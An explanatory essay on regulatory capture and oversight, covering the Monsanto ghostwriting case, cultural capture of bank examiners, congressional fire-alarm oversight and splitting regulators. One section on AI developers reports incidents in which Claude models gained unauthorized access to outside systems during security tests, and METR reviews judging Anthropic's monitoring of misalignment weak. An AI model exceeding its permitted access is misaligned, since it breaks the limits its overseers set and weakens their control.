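The editor, Martin van den Berg, gave reasons besides the hidden authorship. According to *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, he wrote that the review relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored several other long-term studies available at the time. Some of the authors may also have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto.

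The case therefore involves both selection and shaping. A reader who knew that Monsanto had written the review could have discounted it and looked for the missing studies, but the paper appeared under three other names, so readers had no obvious reason to do so.

The review's effect on regulators is less clear. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes Brent Wisner, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, as saying that Monsanto had used the review for over two decades to protect glyphosate sales. The EPA said that it had never relied on the review for its conclusions about glyphosate. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, pointed to thousands of other studies and to the agreement of regulators worldwide, according to the campaign site GMWatch. Pesticide regulators normally receive a manufacturer's unpublished studies directly,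 so they needed a published summary less than doctors, journalists or other scientists did.

A group of toxicologists from universities, consultancies and industry called for the journal to reverse the retraction (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*).

The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous, because a ghostwritten paper can still reach the right conclusion. The emails are unusually good evidence of what Monsanto intended and did. To prove capture, a critic would also have to show that the review moved a regulatory decision away from the public interest, which nobody has clearly done.

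### What can outsiders check about AI developers?

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, including records of how they trained and tested the models and what the models did inside the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. It also gave a fuller version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR has no legal power over Anthropic, but its position resembles that of a regulator that depends on a company for data.

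In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

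This judgement rested partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and removed nothing from it, but the public still can't examine the examples.

Redactions played a larger part in METR's next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and withholding the information may even serve the public, but it also protects a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

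Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's report said about the speed of research. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public sentence was consistent with the estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

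A developer may also fail to disclose something because it doesn't know about it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found that set only in August, while gathering material for METR.

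Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, and the company used Claude to review them. It found no other incidents as serious. No team of people could read that much, so an outside investigator would also have to rely on AI, perhaps a model made by the company under investigation.

### Doesn't the regulator need the industry's data?

Industry often has the best data, and sometimes the only data. A chemical company knows what its factory emits and what a new filter would cost. The EPA's air toxics rules would probably have been worse if the agency had refused to talk to the plants it was regulating. There is also a case for making companies pay for safety tests, since they profit from the product and taxpayers would otherwise pay.

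This is a good reason for a regulator to collect a company's measurements, but a weaker reason to accept the company's choice of studies or its interpretation of them. Monsanto could have supplied its glyphosate studies to the scientific debate without writing a review that appeared independent. Confidentiality is harder to judge, because some secrets are valuable to competitors or dangerous to publish. Even then, a company can usually show an outsider the evidence in private.

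### Which remedies work against which problem?

Independent testing is the most direct way to keep companies from withholding or selecting evidence. A regulator could charge companies for each test and choose the laboratory itself, so that a company couldn't run ten studies and submit only two.

METR's work shows the value of evidence from another source. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that its evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence, including the results of its own tests.

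But a tester that depends on the company's permission is a limited safeguard. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

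Disclosure duties can be cheaper than new tests. If companies had to register each study before starting it, a regulator shown only two of ten studies would know about the other eight and could ask for them. A journal or agency can also require authors to state who wrote and paid for a paper. When a company has good reason to withhold information, an evaluator can at least tell readers whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR negotiated this right for its November assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

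A duty to disclose everything would make overload worse. In the earlier example, the company with 5,000 documents had already disclosed everything. Limits on length would help reduce overload, and courts already impose them on lawyers' briefs. An agency could require each participant to make its case in 50 pages, with the data in an appendix, and could decline to answer arguments that appeared only in the appendix. Congress or the courts would first have to relax the duty to consider every comment. Such a limit could also exclude a valid but complicated objection, and a large company could try to evade it by having several trade associations file separately.

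Funded opponents could help with all of these problems. Wagner suggests appointing advocates for groups that would otherwise be absent from a rulemaking. An advocate with technical training would have good reason to look for the ten important documents and might know where to start, whereas the agency's staff might be reading at random. The political theorist Samuel Bagg also recommends setting organized interests against one another to protect against capture. However, advocates have to be independent of both the industry and the agency. They could also add to the volume by filing thousands of pages in reply.

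Wagner also proposes that courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part in making a rule. This would give the agency a reason to seek out opponents and keep the record readable. The proposal's direct effect might be small, because few disputes reach court. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts had reviewed only 8% of the 90 air toxics rules.

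Bagley, in *The Procedure Fetish*, doubts that strict procedural rules prevent capture as well as lawyers often assume. A new right to comment or appeal is most useful to those who can afford to exercise it repeatedly, so a reform meant to help the public can give a well-funded company another way to exhaust the agency. Registering studies and paying for independent tests seem safer first steps, because neither gives the agency much more to read.

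## Can regulators be captured when nothing is offered to them?

An official who knows the facts, takes no favours and wants no job in the industry may still decide unfairly by trusting its representatives too much. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture. Regulators adopt the industry's outlook because they identify with people in it, see them as having higher status or know them socially.

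### Identity, status and relationships

People favour members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. In one experiment that Kwak cites, people gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. Regulators can come to see the firms they oversee as part of their group. In 2010, staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial company. One of its executives introduced himself to an employee of the company's existing bank regulator, whom he took for a visitor. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

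Kwak thought such loyalties were common partly because so many people moved between the agencies and the banks. Also, no federal agency before 2010 had consumer protection as its main job, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers.

People also defer to those with high status, even when the status is irrelevant. In another experiment, researchers told some participants that they were "stars" because of their trivia scores, although the choice was effectively random. Other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Banks had wealth, glamour and academic prestige. When they asked to use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses, some regulators couldn't follow the mathematics. Those regulators had to choose between a crude old rule that everyone knew was wrong and an untested theory that famous economists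 supported.

Finally, people dislike harming those they see regularly. One employee at the Minerals Management Service's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said nearly all the inspectors there had worked for oil companies. They had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, and some were their lifelong friends.

The experiments show that these tendencies exist, but mostly involved small sums and people with no professional duty to be impartial. They can't show how much these tendencies affect a trained official making a decision that others will review.

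### Persuasion, ambition or sympathy?

Suppose a bank's lawyer tells an official that a proposed rule would make loans more expensive. If the argument alone persuades the official, it should be just as persuasive coming from a consumer group. If the official is hoping for a job at the bank, a better offer elsewhere could change the decision. In cultural capture, the official finds the argument more convincing because the lawyer is a friend or seems brilliant, and may not realize that this is the reason. Kwak thought such beliefs were hard to change because neither a rival offer nor a counterargument addresses their source.

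Motives overlap in practice. An official who wants to work for a bank will be more comfortable believing that whatever helps banks also helps the public.

Kwak used the word "capture" because the industry can get the same result as it would from a bribe. He accepted that many cases would not meet Carpenter and Moss's strict definition. That definition might cover a bank that deliberately befriended its examiners, but it would not cover the inspectors' childhood friendships.

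### A survey of Dutch supervisors

The most direct evidence on identification comes from Veltrop and de Haan's *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014), which surveyed staff at the two Dutch financial supervisors and analysed 254 responses. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate, for example, whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult and whether they usually called the sector "we" rather than "they". The average score was 3.2. Because the survey was anonymous, respondents also rated their own performance as they thought their boss would.

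Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it slightly more, by about 0.18 points for an extra 6.4 years. Each extra point of identification was associated with a performance rating about 0.12 points lower. These estimates imply that an extra 6.4 years in the industry would lower a supervisor's rating by only about 0.02 points through identification.

Even this small effect depends on how Veltrop and de Haan analysed the data. The simple correlation between identification with the industry and performance was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The link appeared only when they compared people who identified equally strongly with their profession as supervisors. People who identified with the industry also tended to identify with their profession, which went with better ratings and so hid the link. Identifying with the industry made almost no difference among people with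 a strong professional identity, but among those with a weak one, an extra point of industry identification went with a performance rating about a quarter of a point lower.

The survey also didn't measure leniency. It asked whether people completed their duties, so a supervisor who was too gentle with banks could score well if the boss shared that outlook. The survey is reasonable evidence that former bankers keep some loyalty to their old industry, but weak evidence that this loyalty makes them worse supervisors.

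### Does familiarity make examiners lenient?

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted to know why the New York Fed had failed to see the financial crisis coming. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access to investigate. Beim concluded that the staff were too deferential to the banks they supervised and afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings.

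Beim's report is valuable because he could question the people involved. But they were explaining a disaster in hindsight, and an examiner who fears the boss may drop a criticism without sympathizing with the bank.

Studies of bank ratings can test for leniency more systematically. American examiners rate banks from 1, the best score, to 5. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (*Noisy Experts?*, 2024) studied banks whose examiners changed regularly, so no examiner should have had consistently better banks than another. They estimated that at each examination, a bank deserving a 2 had a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse, and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1, because of who examined it.

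The examiner's opinion of the bank's managers accounted for about half of the overall rating, and this is where rapport and status could have the most influence. But examiners erred in both directions, which looks more like ordinary disagreement than capture. Their personal judgement also helped predict which banks would get into trouble, and their ratings did better than a simple formula. The study left out the largest banks, which don't change examiners regularly, although Kwak's argument applies most strongly to them.

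*Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) studied banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining. It found that federal supervisors downgraded these banks about twice as often as state supervisors did, and suggested that capture could explain some of the differences between states. State officials may also have been more worried about local jobs and credit.

If working near a bank made examiners more prone to capture, nearby examiners should be more lenient. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, compared the ratings from 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations with ratings predicted from financial and market data. Examiners based more than 50 miles away gave ratings 0.033 of a grade closer to the predictions. Beyhaghi and colleagues think this is because nearby examiners learn things the data don't contain. However, the result doesn't show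 whether nearby examiners were more lenient, because it measures the size of the differences and not whether they favoured the bank.

They also cite a study of supervisors closing local offices, which left examiners farther from the banks. Oversight weakened and the banks took more risk. In that case, at least, what examiners learned by being nearby seems to have mattered more than any sympathy they developed for the banks.

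### Did cultural capture cause lax supervision before 2008?

In the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis, American agencies repeatedly adopted policies that banks wanted. Kwak thought cultural capture had contributed, but there are at least three other explanations.

Regulators may simply have been wrong. Many economists believed that freer financial markets would make credit cheaper and more available, and a policy can be reasonable when officials adopt it and still end badly. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that liberalization was making the financial system less stable. Senior figures criticized him strongly, and policy did not change. Their reaction could reflect a closed culture, or they may have found his warning unconvincing.

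Political pressure is another possibility. Presidents who favoured deregulation, beginning with Ronald Reagan, appointed officials who had long wanted looser rules, so the banks' lobbyists did not need to persuade them.

Finally, regulators lacked some of the powers they needed. The law focused the Federal Reserve's oversight of banking groups on the safety of their banks, and no federal agency had enough authority over the risks that large groups posed to the whole financial system.

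Weak powers don't explain everything, though. The Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital and gained new powers to oversee them in return, but it hardly used those powers. The Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a mortgage lender, backdate new capital to look sounder than it was, which is hard to describe as an honest error. But the office depended on fees from the firms it supervised and seemed to attract them by promising lax regulation, so money explains its conduct at least as well as culture does.

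The timing is also a problem for Kwak's account, since people have always favoured their friends and admired the rich. He replied that the gap between bankers' and officials' pay had grown, and that finance had become so complicated that officials relied more on people they trusted. These changes would explain a gradual increase in banks' influence.

Beyhaghi and colleagues found that Federal Reserve examiners were most lenient, relative to what the banks' data showed, during the crisis and strictest in 2014. Such a shift in the average across a whole country's examiners is more likely to come from a change in policy or in the general mood than from friendships with particular bankers.

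Kwak claimed only that cultural capture had probably lent "a helping hand" to deregulation. That seems fair, but none of these decisions lets us separate its effect from that of other influences. Carpenter and Moss noticed the same weakness in many claims about capture and the crisis, which fitted the story well but had little solid evidence.

### How can anyone tell sympathy from good judgement?

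An official may share an industry's beliefs because those beliefs are correct. Someone who spends years inspecting power lines will probably come to agree with the electricity company about which lines are likely to fail. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, admitted that the hard part of writing about cultural capture was telling it apart from "plain old ideology".

Staff rotation can help show whether examiners have become too friendly with the banks they rate. Suppose the same examiner has given a bank a 2 for years, and a new one gives it a 3, a worse rating. The old examiner may have been too friendly, or the new one may not yet understand the bank. One case can't settle this, but a few hundred could. If banks that received a 3 from a new examiner later lose as much money as other banks rated 3, the newcomers were right. If ratings also become more lenient the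 longer an examiner stays, and the leniency ends when someone else takes over, relationships are the likely cause. The agency would have to fix the rotation dates in advance, since it might otherwise replace examiners just when a bank gets into trouble.

Rotating examiners can't reveal a belief that the whole agency shares, because the new examiner will share it too. To detect such a belief, researchers need to compare the agency with one that has a different culture, or run a test in which officials don't know who is speaking. For example, an agency could give some staff a technical argument under a bank's name and others the same argument under a consumer group's name. If the bank's version persuaded more of them, the argument's quality could not explain the difference.

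Better records would also help. GAO found that examination teams at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, did not have to document the internal discussions or the communications with banks that led to important decisions. Without these records, it is hard to tell when an official's view changed, or after which conversation.

### What would the remedies cost?

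Rotation is the most common remedy. In 2026 GAO urged the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to rotate its case managers, who could oversee the same large bank for years. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the two other main federal bank regulators already rotate theirs every five years. Some FDIC examiners had told GAO that managers overrode their assessments without adequate support, so rotating only the examiners might not be enough.

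Veltrop and de Haan doubted that rotation would help because they thought identification with the industry did not depend on how long someone had been a supervisor. Their estimates, however, show a small but statistically significant increase in identification with length of service. Still, an examiner who moves from one bank to another may feel just as loyal to banking, and loses much of what they learned over years at the first bank.

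Regulators would also lose expertise if they recruited fewer people from the industry. About half of Dutch supervisors came from it, and Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues point out that former bankers may help write and enforce better rules, even if they keep ties to old colleagues. Given how small the effect was in the Dutch survey, excluding former bankers would probably do more harm than good. A team that also includes people from other backgrounds can keep the bankers' knowledge and still question their assumptions. Veltrop and de Haan suggest training and professional groups to strengthen supervisors' own identity, although their survey doesn't show that these work.

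An agency can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against its preferred decision, which requires some staff time but no expertise. Some experimental evidence supports the idea. People playing opposing sides in a lawsuit judged their chances without the usual bias in their own favour once they had to list the weaknesses of their case. In a real agency, however, colleagues can learn to ignore someone who objects to everything.

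Consumer representatives could make officials' contacts less one-sided. In early 2011 the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, estimated that more than 90% of its 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations. Regular access would let consumer groups build relationships with officials too, but a representative who spends years among bankers and regulators may come to share their outlook.

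An agency could keep experienced examiners at their regular banks and still get some of the benefits of rotation by having someone from another region independently rate a random sample of those banks. Comparing both sets of ratings with the banks' later losses would show whether long acquaintance had made the regular examiners better informed or too lenient.

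## How do legislators notice that an agency has been captured?

Comparing examiners' ratings with banks' later losses can expose leniency, but an agency that favours its industry has little reason to order the comparison. Checking therefore falls largely to the legislature that created the agency. By the early 1980s, many observers thought the US Congress neglected this work. It held few hearings on most agencies and approved their budgets and senior appointments with little debate. McCubbins and Schwartz replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that Congress did supervise agencies, but mostly in a way its critics had not counted.

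### Police patrols and fire alarms

In police-patrol oversight, legislators or their staff inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative by reading its files, commissioning audits and questioning its officials. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators give citizens and interest groups the means to examine the agency's decisions and to complain to the agency, the courts or Congress, and then wait for complaints.

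Suppose the agency that regulates the electricity company makes 1,000 decisions a year, and a legislator has time to study 50. Most of the 50 will probably be sound, and any mistakes may have hurt people in other districts, so few voters will thank the legislator. But if the agency wrongly lets the company refuse to connect a new factory, the factory's owner will notice, pay a lawyer to document the mistake, and bring it to the legislator, who can take credit for fixing it. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees often respond to alarms like this to look good to interest groups and constituents.

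McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms, which rely on complaints from affected people, to patrols, in which legislators check a sample of decisions themselves. With alarms, complainants, courts and agencies bear much of the cost of oversight, and legislators can spend their time helping people who will be grateful for it. Alarms might also work better, because a patrol that samples 5% of decisions misses most of the mistakes, and laws are often so vague that a legislator can't recognize a violation until somebody explains the harm.

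### Who gets to sound the alarm?

People can't effectively raise an alarm about an agency's decision if they learn of it too late or have no standing, the legal right to challenge it. In 1987 McCubbins, Noll and Weingast proposed that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policy. An agency that has to publish its proposals and wait for comments can't easily surprise Congress, because the groups that stand to lose have time to warn legislators.

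Legislators can also choose which groups get these rights, a practice political scientists call stacking the deck. A legislature that wanted low electricity prices could make the agency notify a publicly funded consumer advocate of every price review, and let the advocate appeal. One that wanted high profits for the electricity company could give the same rights only to the company. Either legislature would influence prices for years without setting them itself.

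Evidence is mixed on whether administrative procedures help legislators control agencies. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Steven Balla, examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. When the agency invited comments, it responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to help. Balla cautioned that Congress could still have influenced the agency in other ways. In a survey of state officials, Woods found that elected politicians seemed to have less influence over rules where agencies had to analyse the rules' costs and benefits. A procedure may therefore help whoever uses it best, even if its designers meant it to help someone else.

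### Did Congress control the Federal Trade Commission?

The best-known dispute about whether agencies follow their overseers concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust and consumer protection law. In the 1970s it tried to restrict advertising to children, sued the largest oil and cereal companies, and investigated used-car dealers and undertakers. By 1979 critics were calling it a runaway agency. Over the next two years Congress stopped the rule on children's advertising and limited the FTC's powers.

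In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had done what a Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs wanted, rather than acting on its own, and that the subcommittee then changed. After the 1976 election, only two of its six members had served on it before. Its members' average rating from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the Senate average fell from 46 to 38. These ratings correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters.

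Weingast and Moran also examined the commission's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws that protected small businesses or governed the labelling of fur, wool and textiles. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983), a longer version of the paper, presented the analysis as extending Stigler's and Peltzman's theories to include a legislature.

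On this view, rare hearings can be a sign of control, since an agency that expects punishment for disobeying will obey without being punished. But hearings would also be rare if Congress had stopped paying attention, so Weingast and Moran examined the agency's caseload.

Two critics replied in letters to the magazine Regulation. Paul Chassy, a law teacher, thought small-business cases had fallen because a particular chairman left, and consumer cases because the commission had begun to write general rules instead. Robert Katzmann, who had written a book about the commission, objected that the study ignored the House of Representatives and that the subcommittee's turnover coincided with more skilful business lobbying and growing public doubts about regulation. Weingast and Moran answered that the commission's internal habits could not explain why its mix of cases shifted with even small changes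 in the subcommittee. This is a fair reply to Chassy, but a change in public opinion could have influenced both the senators and the commission.

The political scientist Terry Moe made a broader criticism. His 1982 study, which Foote's *Independent Agencies Under Attack* sets beside Weingast and Moran's, found that several independent commissions, including the FTC, changed their behaviour systematically with the president's party. In 1987 Moe published an assessment of the theory of "congressional dominance". Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, quote him as writing that this kind of control may please legislators but doesn't necessarily explain much "about why agencies behave as they do".

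The Consumer Product Safety Commission illustrates Moe's point. Congress made it independent of the president, but according to Foote it lost more than 40% of its staff and almost a quarter of its budget under Ronald Reagan. It also took nearly three years to act on cigarette lighters, which it had acknowledged were a major cause of child deaths.

The two studies suggest that the FTC responded to both Congress and presidents, but neither shows which mattered more. The balance may have shifted since. The American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reports on a conference about a Supreme Court decision that changed the president's power to remove commissioners, whom Congress had protected from dismissal without cause since 1914. If presidents can now remove commissioners more freely, a subcommittee's preferences will probably be a weaker predictor of what the FTC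 does.

### How much oversight do legislators do?

Later research has found more oversight than the complaints of the early 1980s implied. Selin (2023) concludes in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

In *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, Lowande (2018) obtained the correspondence logs of 16 agencies and found that individual legislators do most oversight by contacting agencies privately. Legislators' committee roles and narrow interests in their districts affected these contacts much more than ideological disagreement with the agency, which made little difference. Lowande tested this using the change from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, which put new people in charge of the agencies. If legislators were trying to correct agencies they disagreed with, the pattern of contacts should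 have changed.

More oversight does not necessarily mean less capture, because a legislator who asks an agency to go easier on a factory in their district is also overseeing it. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that researchers know much less about when individual legislators decide to intervene than about the formal tools they could use.

Public hearings seem to change what agencies do. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein collected problems that inspectors general, government auditors and newspaper editorials had identified at agencies, and found that hearings significantly affected the agencies' behaviour. He also thinks Congress is poorly organized to hold hearings. A paper for the Cato Institute argues that the quality of oversight has declined as party leaders have taken power from committees. Congress could well be contacting agencies more often but examining them less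 thoroughly.

### When nobody complains

Fire alarms depend on victims who know they have been harmed. If the electricity agency allows a price of 12 cents when the true cost is 11, customers can't tell from their bills that they are overpaying. People who live near a chemical plant may develop an illness decades after the agency relaxed a limit and never connect the two.

Even victims who know they are being overcharged may have too little at stake to complain. If electricity is priced at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, one cent too high, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year overpays by $100, and proving it would take an accountant months. An alarm that lets victims complain to legislators reduces Olson's collective action problem but doesn't remove it.

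Others stay silent because they depend on the firm or the agency. A contractor who reports unsafe power lines may lose the power company's business. A small bank that thinks its regulator favours a larger rival still faces that regulator's next inspection. An agency's own staff may know the most about the problem but also risk the most by speaking up.

Industry has fewer of these difficulties, and it dominated the comments on the air toxics rules that Wagner and colleagues studied. The law can add to the imbalance. *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency* (Kovacic and Winerman, 2015) points out that courts don't review the commission's decisions to settle cases through its own administrative process or not to prosecute. Nobody can therefore appeal when the commission lets a company off, though the company can appeal if the commission finds against it after a hearing.

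Unequal complaints can bias an agency even if all of them are valid. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are too strict and 50 too lenient. Companies report 80% of the strict mistakes, and the public reports 20% of the lenient ones. If the legislature corrects every reported mistake, 10 strict mistakes and 40 lenient ones remain. The agency started out impartial, but four-fifths of its remaining mistakes favour industry. Its officials will also learn that strictness gets them into trouble, and may become more lenient. This would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition if each company wanted only to correct a real mistake.

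### What false alarms do

Complaints help legislators only if someone has time to check them. Suppose legislative staff receive 1,000 complaints about an agency, of which 50 are valid, and can check 100 chosen at random. On average, they find five valid ones. If false complaints raise the total to 10,000, checking 100 finds an average of only 0.5 valid ones, and the chance of finding none rises from less than 1% to about 60%.

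The false complaints only have to resemble the valid ones closely enough that staff must investigate to tell them apart. A flood of technical documents can similarly exhaust an agency without misleading it. The complaints don't have to come from a company with something to hide. Kovacic and Winerman give the example of petrol prices that rise because a hurricane has closed refineries. Legislators may still insist that the FTC search for a cartel, which takes investigators away from cases more likely to succeed.

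City police have the same problem with burglar alarms. When 92% of a year's alarms in Los Angeles were false, officers often took 45 minutes or more to respond, according to Police Magazine. The city decided to require an owner or security company to verify a break-in before police came. In return, officers would respond to verified alarms within 10 minutes.

Legislators could demand similar proof. Suppose they require complainants to attach documents, and this removes 90% of the 9,950 false complaints but also 20% of the 50 valid ones. That leaves 1,035 complaints, of which 40 are valid, so a check of 100 finds almost four valid ones. The rule is worthwhile on these numbers, but the ten valid complaints it excludes will tend to come from people without lawyers or access to the company's records, who were already the least likely to complain.

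Staff could instead give priority to complainants who have been right before. This would also save time, but it would favour trade associations, which complain often enough to build a record. A penalty for knowingly false complaints does less damage, as long as people who make honest mistakes don't have to fear it.

### Which harms need patrols?

Legislators can probably rely on alarms, rather than looking for cases themselves, when a decision does obvious and substantial harm to someone who can afford to fight it. Federal Express knew what it was losing when the Civil Aeronautics Board refused to let it fly larger jets, and large shippers could see what trucking regulation cost them.

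Legislators need to look for harms that are hidden or slow to appear, that are small for each victim, or that fall on people who are afraid to speak. These include slow-acting pollution, prices based on costs that only the company knows, and lenient inspections of banks or power lines. Corrosive capture often takes these forms because when an agency skips an inspection, there is no decision for anyone to challenge.

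A patrol can be useful without catching every mistake. In the earlier example, auditors who examined 200 of the 1,000 decisions at random would expect to find eight mistakes that favoured industry and two that went against it. They would miss most of the mistakes but learn that the agency's mistakes mostly favoured industry, which they could not have learned from the complaints. The sample has to be random, because a sample based on the complaints would have the same bias as the complaints.

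Legislators get little credit for checking whether an agency has been captured, so the checks are more likely to continue if they assign them to a permanent body with its own staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already does some of this work, as in its review of bank supervision. Feinstein's results suggest that legislators can make good use of such findings in hearings.

### What if the legislature is on the industry's side?

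All of this assumes that legislators want to know. Weingast and Moran concluded that agencies served their committees well enough, but that the committees might not represent Congress. Members from farm states dominated the agriculture committees and oversaw the agencies that served farmers. If a committee shares the industry's interest, it will respond to the industry's complaints, ignore everyone else's and offer no reward to an agency that exposes the industry. Better oversight tools may then make the problem worse. By 1982, 193 statutes let Congress veto agencies' actions, and the only systematic study of these vetoes had found that they mainly increased the power of committees.

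The attack on the FTC may be an example of industry capturing Congress. Pertschuk (1981), who had chaired the commission during the attack, argued that business had won Congress over and then presented the weakening of the commission as regulatory reform. But Pertschuk was defending his own record, and the law that curbed the commission in 1980 needed the support of both chambers, not just one subcommittee. Congress may also have been representing voters who had turned against consumer regulation. A claim that the industry had captured Congress would have to meet the same tests as a claim that it had captured an agency.

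A committee that favours the industry can bury a private report more easily than a published one. Publication lets voters, journalists and the opposing party use the findings, and the opposing party often has the strongest reason to. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* (Lowande and Peck, 2015) studied the 1913 constitutional amendment that let voters elect senators directly, and found support for the idea that the need to win elections makes legislators investigate more vigorously when another party holds the presidency. This rivalry offers some protection when one party has let an industry capture an agency, but very little when both parties depend on the industry.

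## Does dividing oversight among several regulators deter capture?

A legislature that can't watch an agency closely can use a second agency as a safeguard. It can split the work, so that neither agency knows enough for the regulated firm to gain much by capturing it. Or it can give both agencies the same work, so that each can expose the other.

### Splitting the information

A single regulator who holds all the damaging information needs a reward large enough to outweigh any bribe to stay honest. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) modeled dividing the monitoring among several regulators, without assuming that any of them is honest. Each regulator then has less discretion, and the legislature may be able to spend less to keep them all honest.

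Suppose the electricity company runs two power stations of similar design, both cheaper to run than it admits. If the legislature learns the true cost of one, it can guess most of the other's. Hiding both costs is worth $12 million to the company, but hiding one is worth only $2 million if the other is revealed. The cost of influence, θ, is 1, so giving an official $1 costs the company $2.

A single regulator who knows both stations' costs needs a reward of $6 million for reporting them, because the company would pay up to $12 million to keep the regulator silent. If each station has its own regulator, and each regulator expects the other to report, the company would pay either of them no more than $2 million. A reward of $1 million each is then enough, so the legislature pays $2 million in total.

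This saving disappears if one bargain can cover both regulators. With rewards of $1 million each, the company could pay both regulators a total of about $4 million to stay silent and gain $12 million. To prevent that, the rewards have to total $6 million again. Laffont and Martimort showed that separation helps when the regulators propose the deals themselves, but a firm that can approach both at once is harder to stop.

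The saving also depends on hiding both costs being worth more than the combined value of hiding each one alone. If the stations had nothing in common, and hiding either cost were worth $6 million whatever happened to the other, two regulators would need $3 million each, and the legislature would save nothing. If hiding just one were worth $8 million, the regulators would need $4 million each, and dividing oversight would raise the total from $6 million to $8 million.

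### Setting supervisors against each other

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) describes two supervisors who have the same information. Both can take bribes, and both have proof of what they find. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth is rewarded and the one who lied is punished.

Suppose the firm has a rent of 12 to protect and bribery involves no waste. The firm needs both supervisors to lie, so it can offer each 6. The legislature sets the reward and the punishment at 7. The table shows what one supervisor gains, on top of a salary.

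| | The other reports the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the truth | 0 | 7 |
| Takes the bribe and lies | −1 | 6 |

Each supervisor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other does, so both report honestly. The legislature never pays the reward, but it does pay a second salary.

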